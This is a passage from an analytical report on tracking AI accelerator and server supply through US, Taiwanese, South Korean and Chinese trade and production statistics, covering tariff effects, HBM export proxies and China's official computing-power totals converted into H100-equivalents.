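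Waugh calculates that the effective tariff rate in 2025 was 4.5 percent for AI-related imports and 12.1 percent for other imports, with exemptions covering about 69 percent of the AI-related goods. Importers could not have known this in the first quarter of 2025, so some may still have shipped early to avoid tariffs. But the exemptions make early shipment a poor explanation for the sustained growth that followed. In late November 2026, the Trump administration proposed maximum rates of 20 to 40 percent on 14 trading partners, which may soon provide another test of whether importers ship early to avoid tariffs. The proposal came too late to explain October's record imports, except to the extent that companies anticipated it.

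Tariffs also affect which code an importer chooses. When one code is exempt and a similar one isn't, an importer with a borderline product has a reason to argue for the exempt code. If many importers do this, recorded imports rise under the exempt code and fall under the other, even though the goods are the same. Disputes can take years to resolve. *Slip Op. 26-4*, a 2026 trade-court opinion, concerns goods that an importer entered in late 2021 under 8473.30.1180, a code for computer parts.

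The tariff on semiconductor articles creates a further incentive because it depends on the chip's technical characteristics. A company could avoid it by importing a slightly different product or by having a server assembled where the rules are more favourable. The *Implications* post says that most AI servers from Mexico receive favourable treatment under the North American trade agreement, which sets no specific minimum for regional content. Some of the shift from Taiwan to Mexico may therefore reflect tariff rules. Summing the two countries' shipments across the three codes makes the data less sensitive to such choices.

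### From import dollars to accelerators

To convert a year's imports under 8471.50 into a number of accelerators, one needs the value of the imports (*V*), the share of that value that consists of AI servers (*a*), and the average declared value of a server per accelerator inside it (*p*):

accelerators = *V* × *a* ÷ *p*

US imports under the whole of heading 8471 were $88.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to TradeInt's *What are the US top import products in Q1 2026?*, which draws on official import data. That is a rate of $353 billion a year, but it includes laptops and storage drives. The *Implications* figures for Mexico and Taiwan imply a rate of $172 billion a year for servers from those two countries alone. The table assumes $200 billion for 8471.50. If the Census total for a given year is 10 percent higher than that, every number in the table is also 10 percent higher.

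An AI share of 60 percent would leave $80 billion for ordinary servers and other processing units, while a share of 90 percent would leave $20 billion. Either is possible, especially as higher memory prices have made ordinary servers more expensive too.

The value per accelerator depends on the product. A 72-GPU rack declared at $3 million works out to about $42,000 per GPU, and one declared at $4 million works out to about $56,000. Servers built around a cloud company's own chips could be much cheaper, because their price doesn't include Nvidia's margin. The table therefore uses a range of $25,000 to $60,000 per accelerator.

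| AI share of import value | $25,000 per accelerator | $40,000 per accelerator | $60,000 per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 million | 3.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 75% | 6.0 million | 3.8 million | 2.5 million |
| 90% | 7.2 million | 4.5 million | 3.0 million |

The highest estimate is 3.6 times the lowest, even with the import total held fixed. That range is wider than most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales, so this calculation can't make Epoch AI's estimates more precise. It could still reveal a gross error, such as a claim that the United States imported only 500,000 accelerators in a year with $200 billion of server imports. Even at $60,000 each, those accelerators would account for $30 billion, and the other $170 billion would have to be ordinary servers.

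Growth rates are more reliable than levels if *a* and *p* change slowly, which they probably didn't in 2026. If the value of imports rises by 50 percent while more expensive memory raises the value per accelerator by 20 percent, the number of accelerators rises by only 25 percent. The monthly release adjusts total goods imports for price changes (in February 2026, they rose by 3.2 percent in real terms and about 5 percent in nominal terms), but there is no such adjustment for a single HS code. The count also gives old and new accelerators equal weight, so converting it into H100-equivalents requires another assumption about which models arrived.

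### When assembly moves to the United States

The calculation works only for accelerators that arrive inside finished servers, and a smaller share may arrive that way in the future. Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron all announced plans in 2025 to build AI servers in Texas, according to Kelly. The plants would be the first American factories for Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron. Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary that makes servers in Juárez, is investing $150 million in a plant across the border in El Paso County.

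The accelerators in a server assembled in Texas enter the country before assembly, either on boards under 8471.80 or 8473.30 or as separate chips under 8542.31. The finished server is therefore not counted as an import under 8471.50. If TSMC makes the processor in Arizona and a US plant packages it, the accelerator isn't recorded as an import, although its HBM is. The table uses invented prices to show what the customs data would record for one accelerator in a $50,000 server.

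| Where the work takes place | Imports under 8471.50 | Imports under the three codes |
|---|---|---|
| Server assembled abroad | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Server assembled in Texas from imported boards | $0 | $40,000 |
| Chip made and packaged, and server assembled, in the United States | $0 | $0, with $5,000 of HBM under a memory code |

If 30 percent of assembly moved to Texas with no change in the number of accelerators, imports under 8471.50 would fall by 30 percent, but the three-code total would fall by only 6 percent. The three-code total is therefore a better series to follow during the move. It would also become unreliable once chip packaging moved to the United States. That work would then be counted in US production statistics, where the figures for servers are weak.

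Kelly cautions that companies don't always complete the investments they announce. The new American plants had not visibly reduced imports, at least through mid-2026. Mexico exported nearly as much server hardware in six months as it had under all of heading 8471 in 2025, and US goods imports from both Mexico and Taiwan reached record highs in July, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026).

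## Monthly statistics from Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea record AI hardware before it reaches a US port, and most of their figures come out sooner than US customs data. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, while Taiwan makes and packages most accelerators and assembles many servers. Taiwan produces more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand* (2026). The Bank of Korea described Taiwan as the link between Korean chip makers and American companies in a November 2026 report, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

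The table gives the latest figures as of early December 2026. Growth is from a year earlier unless the table says otherwise.

| Series | Period | Level | Growth | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, chip exports, first 10 days | November 1–10 | $16.6 billion | 331% | November 11 |
| Korea, chip exports, first 20 days | November 1–20 | $38.5 billion | About 295% | November 23 |
| Korea, chip exports, full month | November | $63.0 billion | 265% | December 1 |
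| Korea, chip production | October | – | −7.4% on the month | November 30 |
| Taiwan, customs exports | October | $96.8 billion | 58.9% | November 9 |
| TSMC revenue | October | NT$586.9 billion | 59.7% | November 10 |
| Taiwan, export orders | October | $123.8 billion | 78.3% | November 20 |
| Taiwan, industrial production index | October | 151.3 | 29.8% | November 24 |

### Taiwan's exports, orders and production

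Taiwan's Ministry of Finance publishes customs exports, which count goods that leave the island. Information, communication and audio-video products, a group that includes servers, accounted for $47.6 billion of October's exports, nearly half the total, according to NOWnews' *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026). Electronic components, which include chips, added $32.7 billion. Neither group isolates AI hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan's October exports hit record $61.8 bn, surge 49.7% on AI boom* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the ministry attributed growth in exports to the United States mainly to new graphics cards, some of which go into gaming PCs.

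Export values also include components that Taiwan bought elsewhere. Taiwan's imports grew by 75.1 percent in the year to October, faster than its exports. In *美國「川普解放日」滿一週年之回顧與後續發展* (2026), Taiwan's central bank (中央銀行) attributes much of the earlier rise in imports from Asia to the AI supply chain. When Korean memory becomes more expensive, Taiwanese servers that contain it usually do too, so the price rise appears in both countries' exports.

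Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs publishes data on export orders, which are orders that companies in Taiwan receive from foreign customers, wherever those companies make the goods. Suppose an American cloud company orders $10 million of servers from a Taiwanese firm, which assembles them in Mexico using $7 million of parts from Taiwan. Export orders rise by $10 million, but Taiwan's customs exports rise by only $7 million. If the firm assembled the same servers in Taiwan, customs exports would rise by $10 million instead. Export orders are therefore better for following Taiwanese server makers as they move work to Mexico and Texas, while customs exports better measure what Taiwan itself ships.

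Taiwan's export orders in October were 28 percent higher than its customs exports. Companies may deliver an order months after receiving it, so this gap doesn't measure production abroad. The ministry also asks companies what they expect next month. The resulting index for information and communication products in November was 47.8, according to 聯合新聞網's *外銷訂單連21紅 10月金額1,238億美元、年增78%雙創新高* (2026). A value below 50 means a decline. The ministry attributed the expected decline mainly to phones, but someone who knew only the index could easily have thought it meant a decline in AI servers.

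The same ministry's industrial production index measures volume, so it should exclude price changes. In the third quarter of 2026, the value of Taiwan's manufacturing output rose 43.1 percent from a year earlier, while the volume index rose 23.1 percent, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體、伺服器帶動！第3季製造業產值逾7.5兆元 連11季正成長* (2026). Dividing 1.431 by 1.231 gives an average price increase of about 16 percent. The value of integrated circuit output rose 59.2 percent. The comparable volume index was up 26.5 percent in September, so higher prices and a more expensive mix of chips probably account for much of that growth too.

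Server production is erratic even when measured by volume. Output of computers, electronics and optical products fell by 15.4 percent from August to September because server makers changed their product mix, according to 聯合新聞網's *9月製造業生產低於預期*. The manufacturing index was 143.3 in September, below the ministry's forecast of at least 146.0, but 154.6 in October, above its forecast of at most 145.9. The October result was higher largely because server production was much stronger than expected, as 聯合新聞網's *AI應用拓展、半導體鏈擴產 工業、製造業10月生產指數攀峰* reports. Year-on-year growth in the category that includes servers rose from 46 percent in September to 131 percent in October. Demand for AI hardware is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so an average over several months is a safer guide to it.

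A series for servers alone would help, and the ministry has published one in the past. 經濟部's *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2025) put server exports at $15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2024, up 159 percent, with 78.9 percent going to the United States. More than 90 percent of the servers made in Taiwan were for direct export. However, this series also combines AI servers with ordinary ones, and the American and Taiwanese customs services sometimes classify servers under different codes.

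### TSMC's monthly revenue

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month, normally by the 10th of the following month. No American chip company reports that often. The rule also covers server makers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, but TSMC's figure is the most useful for tracking accelerators because TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs and sits at an earlier step in production. Its revenue comes from selling wafers and packaging at its own prices, so it wouldn't rise just because Nvidia increased its profit margin.

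TSMC's October revenue was 14.7 percent higher than September's, according to NOWnews' *台積電10月營收出爐！5868.9億元創歷史新高 年增近6成* (2026). TSMC separates phones from high-performance computing only in its quarterly results, and high-performance computing includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. A strong month may therefore reflect a new phone. To infer the growth of accelerators, one has to assume their share of revenue, as with the WSTS logic category. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41.2 percent higher in US dollars than a year earlier. If accelerators made up 30 percent of revenue in the earlier quarter and everything else grew by 20 percent, accelerator revenue grew by 91 percent; with a 40 percent share, it grew by 73 percent.

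The growth rate depends on the currency used. The same third-quarter revenue rose by 50.9 percent in Taiwan dollars and by 41.2 percent in US dollars, the rate given in the investor site AktienCheck's *TSMC Aktie* (2026). The rates differ because each US dollar was worth about 7 percent more in Taiwan dollars than a year earlier. TSMC bills most customers in US dollars, so the 41.2 percent figure is closer to the growth in what customers paid.

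Some news reports obscure the difference between growth in US dollars and growth in Taiwan dollars. The Tribune's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $46.72 billion, against $30.95 billion a year earlier, again an increase of 50.9 percent. The Tribune evidently converted both years at the same exchange rate, so the figures are in US dollars but the growth rate is still the one in Taiwan dollars. The choice of currency also affects the growth rate of Taiwan's customs exports, which rose by 58.9 percent in US dollars and 66.6 percent in Taiwan dollars in the year to October.

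### South Korea's early trade figures

The Korea Customs Service publishes exports for the first 10 days of each month and then for the first 20. The trade ministry publishes full-month figures on the first day of the following month. These are probably the fastest official figures on any part of the AI hardware supply chain, and they come from customs declarations rather than a sample of companies. They include total chip exports, and semiconductors made up more than half of Korea's exports in November 2026.

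South Korea's early figures for a month can mislead. Chip exports in the first 10 days of November were 331 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Exports more than double in 1st 10 days of November* (2026). The increase was about 295 percent over the first 20 days, calculated from export shares in The Korea Times' *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026), and 264.9 percent over the whole month, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026). Applying the 10-day rate to the whole month would have given a forecast of about $74 billion in chip exports, 18 percent too high.

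The calendar is part of the reason. Customs offices and exporters do less on weekends and holidays, so statisticians also compare daily averages:

adjusted growth = (exports this year ÷ working days this year) ÷ (exports last year ÷ working days last year) − 1

South Korea counts working days in half-day units. Moon (2020), for example, reports 23 working days in November 2020 and 23.5 a year earlier. Counting each Saturday as half a day gives 23 days for November 2026, which reproduces the average of $5.29 billion a day in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. By the same method, the first 10 days of November contained 7.5 working days in 2026 and 7 in 2025. Adjusted chip export growth is then 302 percent for the first 10 days and 257 percent for the month, so the early figure overstated the month's growth even after adjustment.

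Holidays that move between months cause larger distortions. Korea's Chuseok holiday fell in October in 2025 and in September in 2026. Total exports in October 2026 were therefore 93.7 percent higher than a year earlier before adjustment and 76.1 percent higher after it, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea exports extend robust growth on AI-fuelled chip boom* (2026). Applying the same adjustment to chips reduces their growth from 259 to about 226 percent. This may overcorrect, because chip plants run through weekends and holidays and can ship the accumulated output afterwards. Taiwan has a similar problem with the Lunar New Year, which reduced growth in February 2026. Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Surge to Record High in October* avoids most of this distortion by combining January and February, which gives growth of 44.5 percent.

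Later revisions are small in comparison. A month later, the trade ministry changed October's total export growth from 93.7 to 93.9 percent. The Ministry of Science and ICT publishes its own figures on technology exports in the middle of each month. It put October's chip exports at $56.47 billion, according to WAM's *Korea's ICT exports record highest-ever growth in October* (2026). That is almost exactly the trade ministry's figure, presumably because both ministries use the same customs declarations.

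Korea's semiconductor production index measures volume and is published about a month after the period it covers. Chip production fell by 7.4 percent from September to October 2026, partly because companies made less DRAM, according to The Korea Times' *Industrial output, retail sales, facility investment fall in October triple whammy* (2026). Yet the value of chip exports in October was 3.6 times its level a year earlier. The two growth rates cover different periods, so the price rise can't be calculated from them, but a fall in volume during an export boom is consistent with the steep rise in memory prices. The index is also volatile. Even though demand for AI chips was growing throughout, the index fell by 26.5 percent in October 2025 after rising by about 20 percent the month before, figures reported in The Korea Herald's *Industrial output falls in Oct. on base effect of chip production*.

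### Whether trade data can isolate HBM

HBM has no customs code of its own in Korea. Most of it is classified as multichip packages, which combine several chips in one unit, according to 세계일보's *수출 하방 받치는 HBM 등 복합구조칩·SSD…11개월째 세자릿수↑*. Exports in this category were $14.0 billion in November 2026, up 198.9 percent. They totalled $114.2 billion from January to November, about a quarter of all chip exports. The category grew more slowly than chip exports as a whole in November, so products outside it, including ordinary memory, accounted for most of the growth.

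HBM doesn't account for the whole category either. Exports of multichip packages were $49.3 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI put the global HBM market at $35 billion. Even if Korea had made all of that HBM and exported it under this code, 29 percent of the category's exports would have been other products.

Korean newspapers follow an average price for "HBM-related" exports, which are probably the same category because the monthly values are similar. *HBM 수출단가 두달새 31%↑… 8월 반도체 수출 ‘역대 최대’* (송, 2026) reports exports of 132 million units in July 2026. Recent Nvidia accelerators use eight stacks of HBM each. If every unit were a stack, one month's exports would supply about 16.6 million accelerators, more than twice the highest estimate of annual US imports in the previous section. Most of the units must therefore be cheaper products, such as memory packages for phones.

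The average price can therefore change when no individual price does. Suppose Korea exports 95 phone packages at $30 each and 5 HBM stacks at $600 each, for an average of $58.50. If it exports 93 phone packages and 7 stacks at the same prices the next month, the average rises 19 percent to $69.90, which matches the reported increase from May to June 2026. The opposite shift could explain why the reported average fell 3.6 percent in August, after rising 87 percent between March and July. Some analysts read the August fall as an early sign that competition was lowering HBM prices, but an industry source quoted in *HBM 수출단가, 5개월 만에 내렸다* (송, 2026) warned against drawing conclusions because the data include other goods, even equipment.

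Another way to find HBM in trade data is to look at where Korea's memory exports go. HBM stacks for American customers usually go to TSMC for packaging, so customs records list them as exports to Taiwan. Korean memory exports to Taiwan rose from $14.5 billion in 2024 to $27.1 billion in 2025, according to 自由財經's *台灣暴掃南韓記憶體！背後真相有玄機* (2026). These exports equalled 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM market in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025. That is a surprisingly good match for such a simple proxy, but two years aren't enough to show that it is reliable. The proxy also includes ordinary memory bought by Taiwan's electronics companies and misses HBM made outside Korea. Total Korean chip exports to Taiwan would be a less precise proxy. They were $36.8 billion in 2025, more than the entire estimated HBM market, according to Kim's *Taiwan’s share of Korean chip exports more than doubles*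 (2026).

In August 2026 DIGITIMES reported that Korean HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan to Malaysia. A forecaster who followed only exports to Taiwan could have mistaken this shift for weaker demand. Including exports to Malaysia would fix that but add ordinary memory, because many chip companies package and test products there. The best public proxy is probably multichip exports to Taiwan and Malaysia together, which exclude ordinary memory chips as well as phone packages that go to assembly plants in China or Vietnam. This measure would still rise with prices because it is in dollars.

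Korea's exports of "computers" are a worse measure, despite growing by 410 percent in the year to November. Solid-state drives made up $6.9 billion of the $7.1 billion total. Many of the drives go into AI data centres, but the drives themselves contain no accelerators.

### One quarter of accelerators, from memory to server

This example uses the accelerators that Nvidia shipped in its quarter from July 27 to October 25, 2026. Epoch AI dates packaging to about eight weeks before shipment. The other timings are illustrative assumptions: HBM leaves Korea two weeks before packaging, TSMC bills Nvidia at the time of packaging, and a manufacturer in Taiwan exports the finished server four weeks after Nvidia ships the accelerator.

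| Step | Dates in 2026 | Series to check | All data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM leaves Korea | May 18 – August 16 | Multichip exports, May to August | By September 20 |
| TSMC packages the accelerator | June 1 – August 30 | TSMC revenue, June to August | About September 10 |
| Nvidia ships it | July 27 – October 25 | Nvidia's quarterly revenue | By November 20 |
| The server leaves Taiwan | August 24 – November 22 | Exports of information and communication products, September to November | Early December |

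On these assumptions, the Korean and TSMC data were complete about two months before Nvidia reported. Taiwanese server exports came too late to predict Nvidia's revenue, but they are closer to the compute buildout because the servers' next step is a data centre.

The early data were mixed. South Korea's "HBM-related" exports fell from $12.7 billion in June to $10.1 billion in July, then recovered somewhat in August. TSMC's revenue rose from NT$468 billion in July to NT$515 billion in August. The fall in exports might have meant fewer accelerators or fewer phone packages, and the rise at TSMC might have come from accelerators or from processors for new phones. A forecaster in mid-September would have had timely figures but no good way to choose between these explanations.

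Comparing the same calendar quarter in every series would have been worse. HBM that left Korea from July to September would have gone into accelerators that Nvidia shipped from September 9 to December 9. Only about half of those shipments would fall in Nvidia's October quarter. With exports growing this fast, the mismatch alone could make HBM supply appear to far exceed accelerator sales.

The lags can change. If TSMC held an extra month's stock of HBM, the relevant exports would begin in mid-April instead of mid-May. Companies often build up stock when they fear a shortage, which was a reasonable fear in 2026. Exports could then rise for months before accelerator shipments did.

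### Testing whether the series predict sales

A useful test would compare forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue with and without the Asian data. Nvidia already publishes guidance on next quarter's total revenue, so Korean exports are worth adding only if they reduce the error that remains after accounting for it. A high correlation between exports and revenue would be much weaker evidence, because anything that grew quickly after 2023 would correlate with Nvidia's sales. The AI boom has produced fewer than 20 quarters of data, and memory prices behaved very differently in the most recent ones.

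The monthly figures are hard to predict. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics forecast that Taiwan's exports would grow 34.0 percent in September 2026, but they grew 60.9 percent. Its economist said that she and others had overlooked a sharp fall in server shipments in September 2025, which made growth a year later look larger. Comparing September with the average of the preceding three months would have avoided that error.

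Tariffs could also distort the figures by prompting companies to ship early. *美國關稅政策與臺灣對美出口分析* (葉 and 劉, 2026) examined US imports from Taiwan over the first three quarters of 2025 to see whether this happened while new American tariffs were on hold. It found a fairly clear effect in traditional manufacturing but little in information and electronics products, which make up nearly 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. The import surge that de Soyres and colleagues linked to tariffs mostly came before that pause. The Taiwanese result is therefore further evidence that early shipment doesn't explain the later growth, which makes Taiwan's export figures more credible as a measure of demand.

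## China's chip output and computing-power statistics

Taiwan's and South Korea's figures cover the production and shipment of AI hardware, so forecasters must infer the resulting computing capacity. The Chinese government publishes a figure for the capacity itself. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was still giving this total on November 24, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). China also publishes a monthly count of chips, but it is a much worse guide to AI hardware.

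### The monthly count of chips

The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) measures chip output by the number of integrated circuits produced. Chinese plants made 497.6 billion from January to October 2026, 23 percent more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China’s electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026). The official electronics statistics cover companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) from their main business, according to the government website gov.cn. That threshold excludes only small firms, so it probably leaves out few accelerators.

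NBS combines January and February in one release because of the Lunar New Year. Local statistics follow the same calendar. For example, a chart in the Shanghai Bureau of Statistics' *2025年1-10月本市规模以上工业企业生产情况* goes from the full year 2024 directly to January–February 2025. The first production data for a new year therefore arrive in March, and they don't show whether a change began in January or February.

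The official growth rate of 23 percent does not match the published totals. In 2025, gov.cn reported output of 386.6 billion chips for January to October, and the increase from that figure to 497.6 billion is 28.7 percent. A 23 percent increase would imply a 2025 figure of about 404.6 billion. NBS may have revised the 2025 figure, or the set of companies in the survey may have changed. Some firms grow past the revenue threshold each year and enter the survey. If NBS compares their output with what the same firms made a year earlier, its growth rate excludes the effect of their entry, whereas a comparison of two published totals includes it. The official rate is therefore probably the safer one to use.

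Even if NBS fixed these problems, its count would still be a poor measure of AI hardware production, because it gives a simple controller and an AI accelerator equal weight. Suppose two million of the chips made in those ten months were accelerators. Chinese plants made about 1.6 billion chips a day, so two million is less than two minutes of output. Doubling the number of accelerators would raise the total by 0.0004 percent.

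The chip count can even fall while the computing capacity produced rises. A wafer that yields 60 accelerator dies might otherwise yield 15,000 controllers for household appliances. If a plant switched 1,000 wafers a month from controllers to accelerators, the recorded output from those wafers would fall from 15 million chips a month to 60,000, but their total computing capacity would be far greater.

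Even specialists treat the chip count as a measure of computing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, ranks provinces by their computing industries. Its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) uses the number of integrated circuits as its indicator of "computing chips". By this measure, the western province of Gansu is among the leaders, listed ahead of Shanghai and Beijing, although it is known for packaging ordinary chips, not for making AI processors.

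### What "intelligent computing power" includes

Chinese statistics divide computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity, as CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)* (2026) explains. Intelligent computing power is roughly the capacity of servers that contain AI accelerators. The two official ways of counting it can give very different results.

CAICT estimates the equipment in the country from sales:

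intelligent computing power = sum over the past six years of (AI servers shipped × their average performance)

By this method, China had 289.4 EFLOPS at the end of 2023 from about 1.14 million AI servers, an average of 254 trillion operations per second per server. General computing and supercomputers brought the total to 435 EFLOPS. The formula assumes that every server works for six years and then leaves the stock. It also counts servers that buyers haven't installed yet.

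MIIT counts computing infrastructure instead, and its total for the same date was 230 EFLOPS, barely half as much. Servers in warehouses and in small company computer rooms could account for some of the difference, but CAICT gives both totals without reconciling them. CAICT's earlier *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, which put the national total at 135 EFLOPS, left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and excluded PCs and phones from general computing.

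Both totals for 2023 are in FP32, or 32-bit arithmetic. MIIT has since announced its intelligent computing figures in FP16, or 16-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform much faster. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its specialised AI circuits, but about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. An H100 can therefore add about 15 times as much to an FP16 total as to an FP32 total.

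This makes the older targets a poor basis for comparison. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power, of which 35 percent, or about 105 EFLOPS, would be intelligent computing power. The official figure for intelligent computing power had reached 788 EFLOPS by June 2025. China may well have built more than it planned, but a switch from FP32 to FP16 could explain most or all of the gap.

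The more recent totals appear comparable. The June 2025 total comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the December 2025 total from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The March 2026 total comes from etnet's *工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定* (2026), and the June 2026 total from 周 and 唐's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). The September 2025 figure is derived from the growth rate that MIIT announced a year later.

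| End of | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Increase over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

Only the reports for March and June 2026 specify FP16. But MIIT reported growth of 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which matches an increase from 788 to 2,185, so the 788 figure is presumably in FP16 as well.

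The unusually large increase in the last quarter of 2025 may have come from operators hurrying to finish projects by the end of the year. The December figure also comes from another agency, the National Data Administration, which may have counted differently. From December to September the total grew at an annual rate of about 92 percent, so that one quarter contributed a lot to the headline rate of 146 percent. If China adds another 407 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2026, year-on-year growth will fall to about 89 percent even though construction has not slowed.

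### Installed, occupied and usable capacity

China's computing-power total most likely measures installed capacity and excludes planned projects, because MIIT describes it as a level the country has "reached" and Huanqiu reports it alongside the number of data-centre racks "in use". The total is a theoretical peak, which assumes that every chip runs at full speed all the time.

MIIT gets its information partly from an automated national monitoring system, which 周 and 唐 describe. In April 2026 it still listed full coverage by automated monitoring as a goal, according to etnet. Operators also report their own capacity. For example, the Shanghai Municipal Data Bureau requires suppliers that join the city's computing platform to declare the type and scale of their resources (*关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026).

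As monitoring expands, the total can rise without any construction. If a system that covered 60 percent of the country's capacity a year ago now covers 80 percent, reported growth of 146 percent corresponds to actual growth of 85 percent:

actual growth = 2.46 × (0.60 ÷ 0.80) − 1 = 0.85

These coverage rates are invented, but they show how sensitive the growth rate is to a change that MIIT doesn't quantify in its announcements.

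The official occupancy rate, which 周 and 唐 report as 71.4 percent for June 2026, is the share of racks that contain equipment. It can look like a measure of use, but the equipment may be idle. Local governments have a reason to report high occupancy, because the 2023 action plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where the rate was below 50 percent.

A national platform could schedule 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, which is 7 percent of the intelligent computing total for the same date. The other 93 percent may still have been usable, because a large internet company can fill its own data centres without offering them to a government platform. The platform monitored 1,129 facilities.

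There is better evidence that some of the installed capacity is little used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) found that the use of AI computing facilities varied widely, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned investment platforms. CAICT is MIIT's own institute, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem. Forecasters estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies can use should therefore treat the official total as an upper limit on what the counted facilities can deliver.

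### Converting the total into H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is a unit of 8-bit performance, while the Chinese total is in 16-bit operations. The conversion needs several assumptions:

- The September 2026 total is in FP16, like the June total.
- It is the sum of chips' peak rates and includes no general-purpose servers.
- The chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, as the H100 does.
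- The peak rates exclude "sparsity", a feature that doubles a chip's advertised speed but works only when half of certain numbers in a calculation are zero.

Under these assumptions, the doubling for 8-bit arithmetic applies equally to the Chinese chips and to the H100, and cancels out:

2,592 EFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents

(One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS.) The last two assumptions are the easiest to doubt, and the table shows what happens if they are wrong.

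| Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 2.6 million |
| Chips that provide half the total gain no speed from 8-bit arithmetic | 2.0 million |
| All the peak rates include sparsity | 1.3 million |

If the total were in ordinary FP32 instead, the same calculation would give about 39 million H100-equivalents, which is not believable.

The result measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number of chips. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China to comply with American export rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit performance, so a million H20s add only about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The official total rose by about 1.6 million H100-equivalents over the year to September 2026. Imports and domestic production, including estimated sales by Huawei and Cambricon, would have to account for that increase.

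The most direct outside comparison is an estimate by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports it as 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, or 2.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure is also in FP16. The official total had already passed that estimate by September. The projected growth of 87.9% implies an IDC figure of about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, compared with the official 1,590.

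The sources agree to within 16 percent, which is reassuring, but IDC's figures have changed a lot. In February 2025, IDC and Inspur expected 1,037.3 EFLOPS for that year, as 谷 reported, and their later figure was about a third higher. The sources also aren't fully independent, since CAICT uses IDC data.

CAICT's newer equipment count is even closer, at 782 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity in June 2025, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026). That is within 1 percent of MIIT's 788, but the match is weaker support than it looks because CAICT belongs to the ministry and the two institutions' methods gave totals that differed by almost a factor of two for 2023. If CAICT was still counting in FP32, the match is a coincidence.

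Counts of known facilities can't show whether China's official computing-power total is accurate. De Soyres and colleagues use Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers, which covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and they treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Even an accurate official total should therefore be well above the database's count for China.

### Chips that cross the border

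Trade data provide a partial check on the official total because China imports many of its accelerators. De Soyres and colleagues found that Chinese imports under the three codes for servers, boards and parts grew in 2024 and surged in early 2025, probably because buyers were stocking up. Imports then fell in the second quarter of 2025, amid geopolitical tensions and restrictions on high-tech exports. The official computing total still more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026. The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because companies could have installed hardware from stock or bought more Chinese chips.

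Factories in China also put some imported parts into products for export, which adds nothing to computing capacity in Chinese data centres.

Partner countries' figures for this trade can disagree even when every declaration is accurate. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells servers for $100 million to a distributor in Hong Kong and declares Hong Kong as the destination. The distributor resells them to a data centre in Shenzhen for $108 million, and freight and insurance cost another $2 million. Taiwan records $100 million of exports to Hong Kong and none to mainland China. China records $110 million of imports with Taiwan as the country of origin. Adding Hong Kong's imports to the mainland's would count the same servers twice, for a total of $210 million.

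Countries also classify the same hardware differently, as the United States and Taiwan do. Timing also creates differences, because a shipment that leaves in late December may reach a Chinese port in January.

Customs statistics add up declarations, so they also omit undeclared shipments. If an importer declares accelerators as some other product, their value is counted in total imports but not under the AI-related codes. The exporting country may have recorded the same chips as a sale to a third country, which makes the third country's AI imports look too large.

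Subtracting one country's figures from another's doesn't measure this trade. In the Hong Kong example, China's recorded imports from Taiwan exceed Taiwan's recorded exports to China. Undeclared goods push the difference the other way, so the two effects can cancel out and make the figures match.

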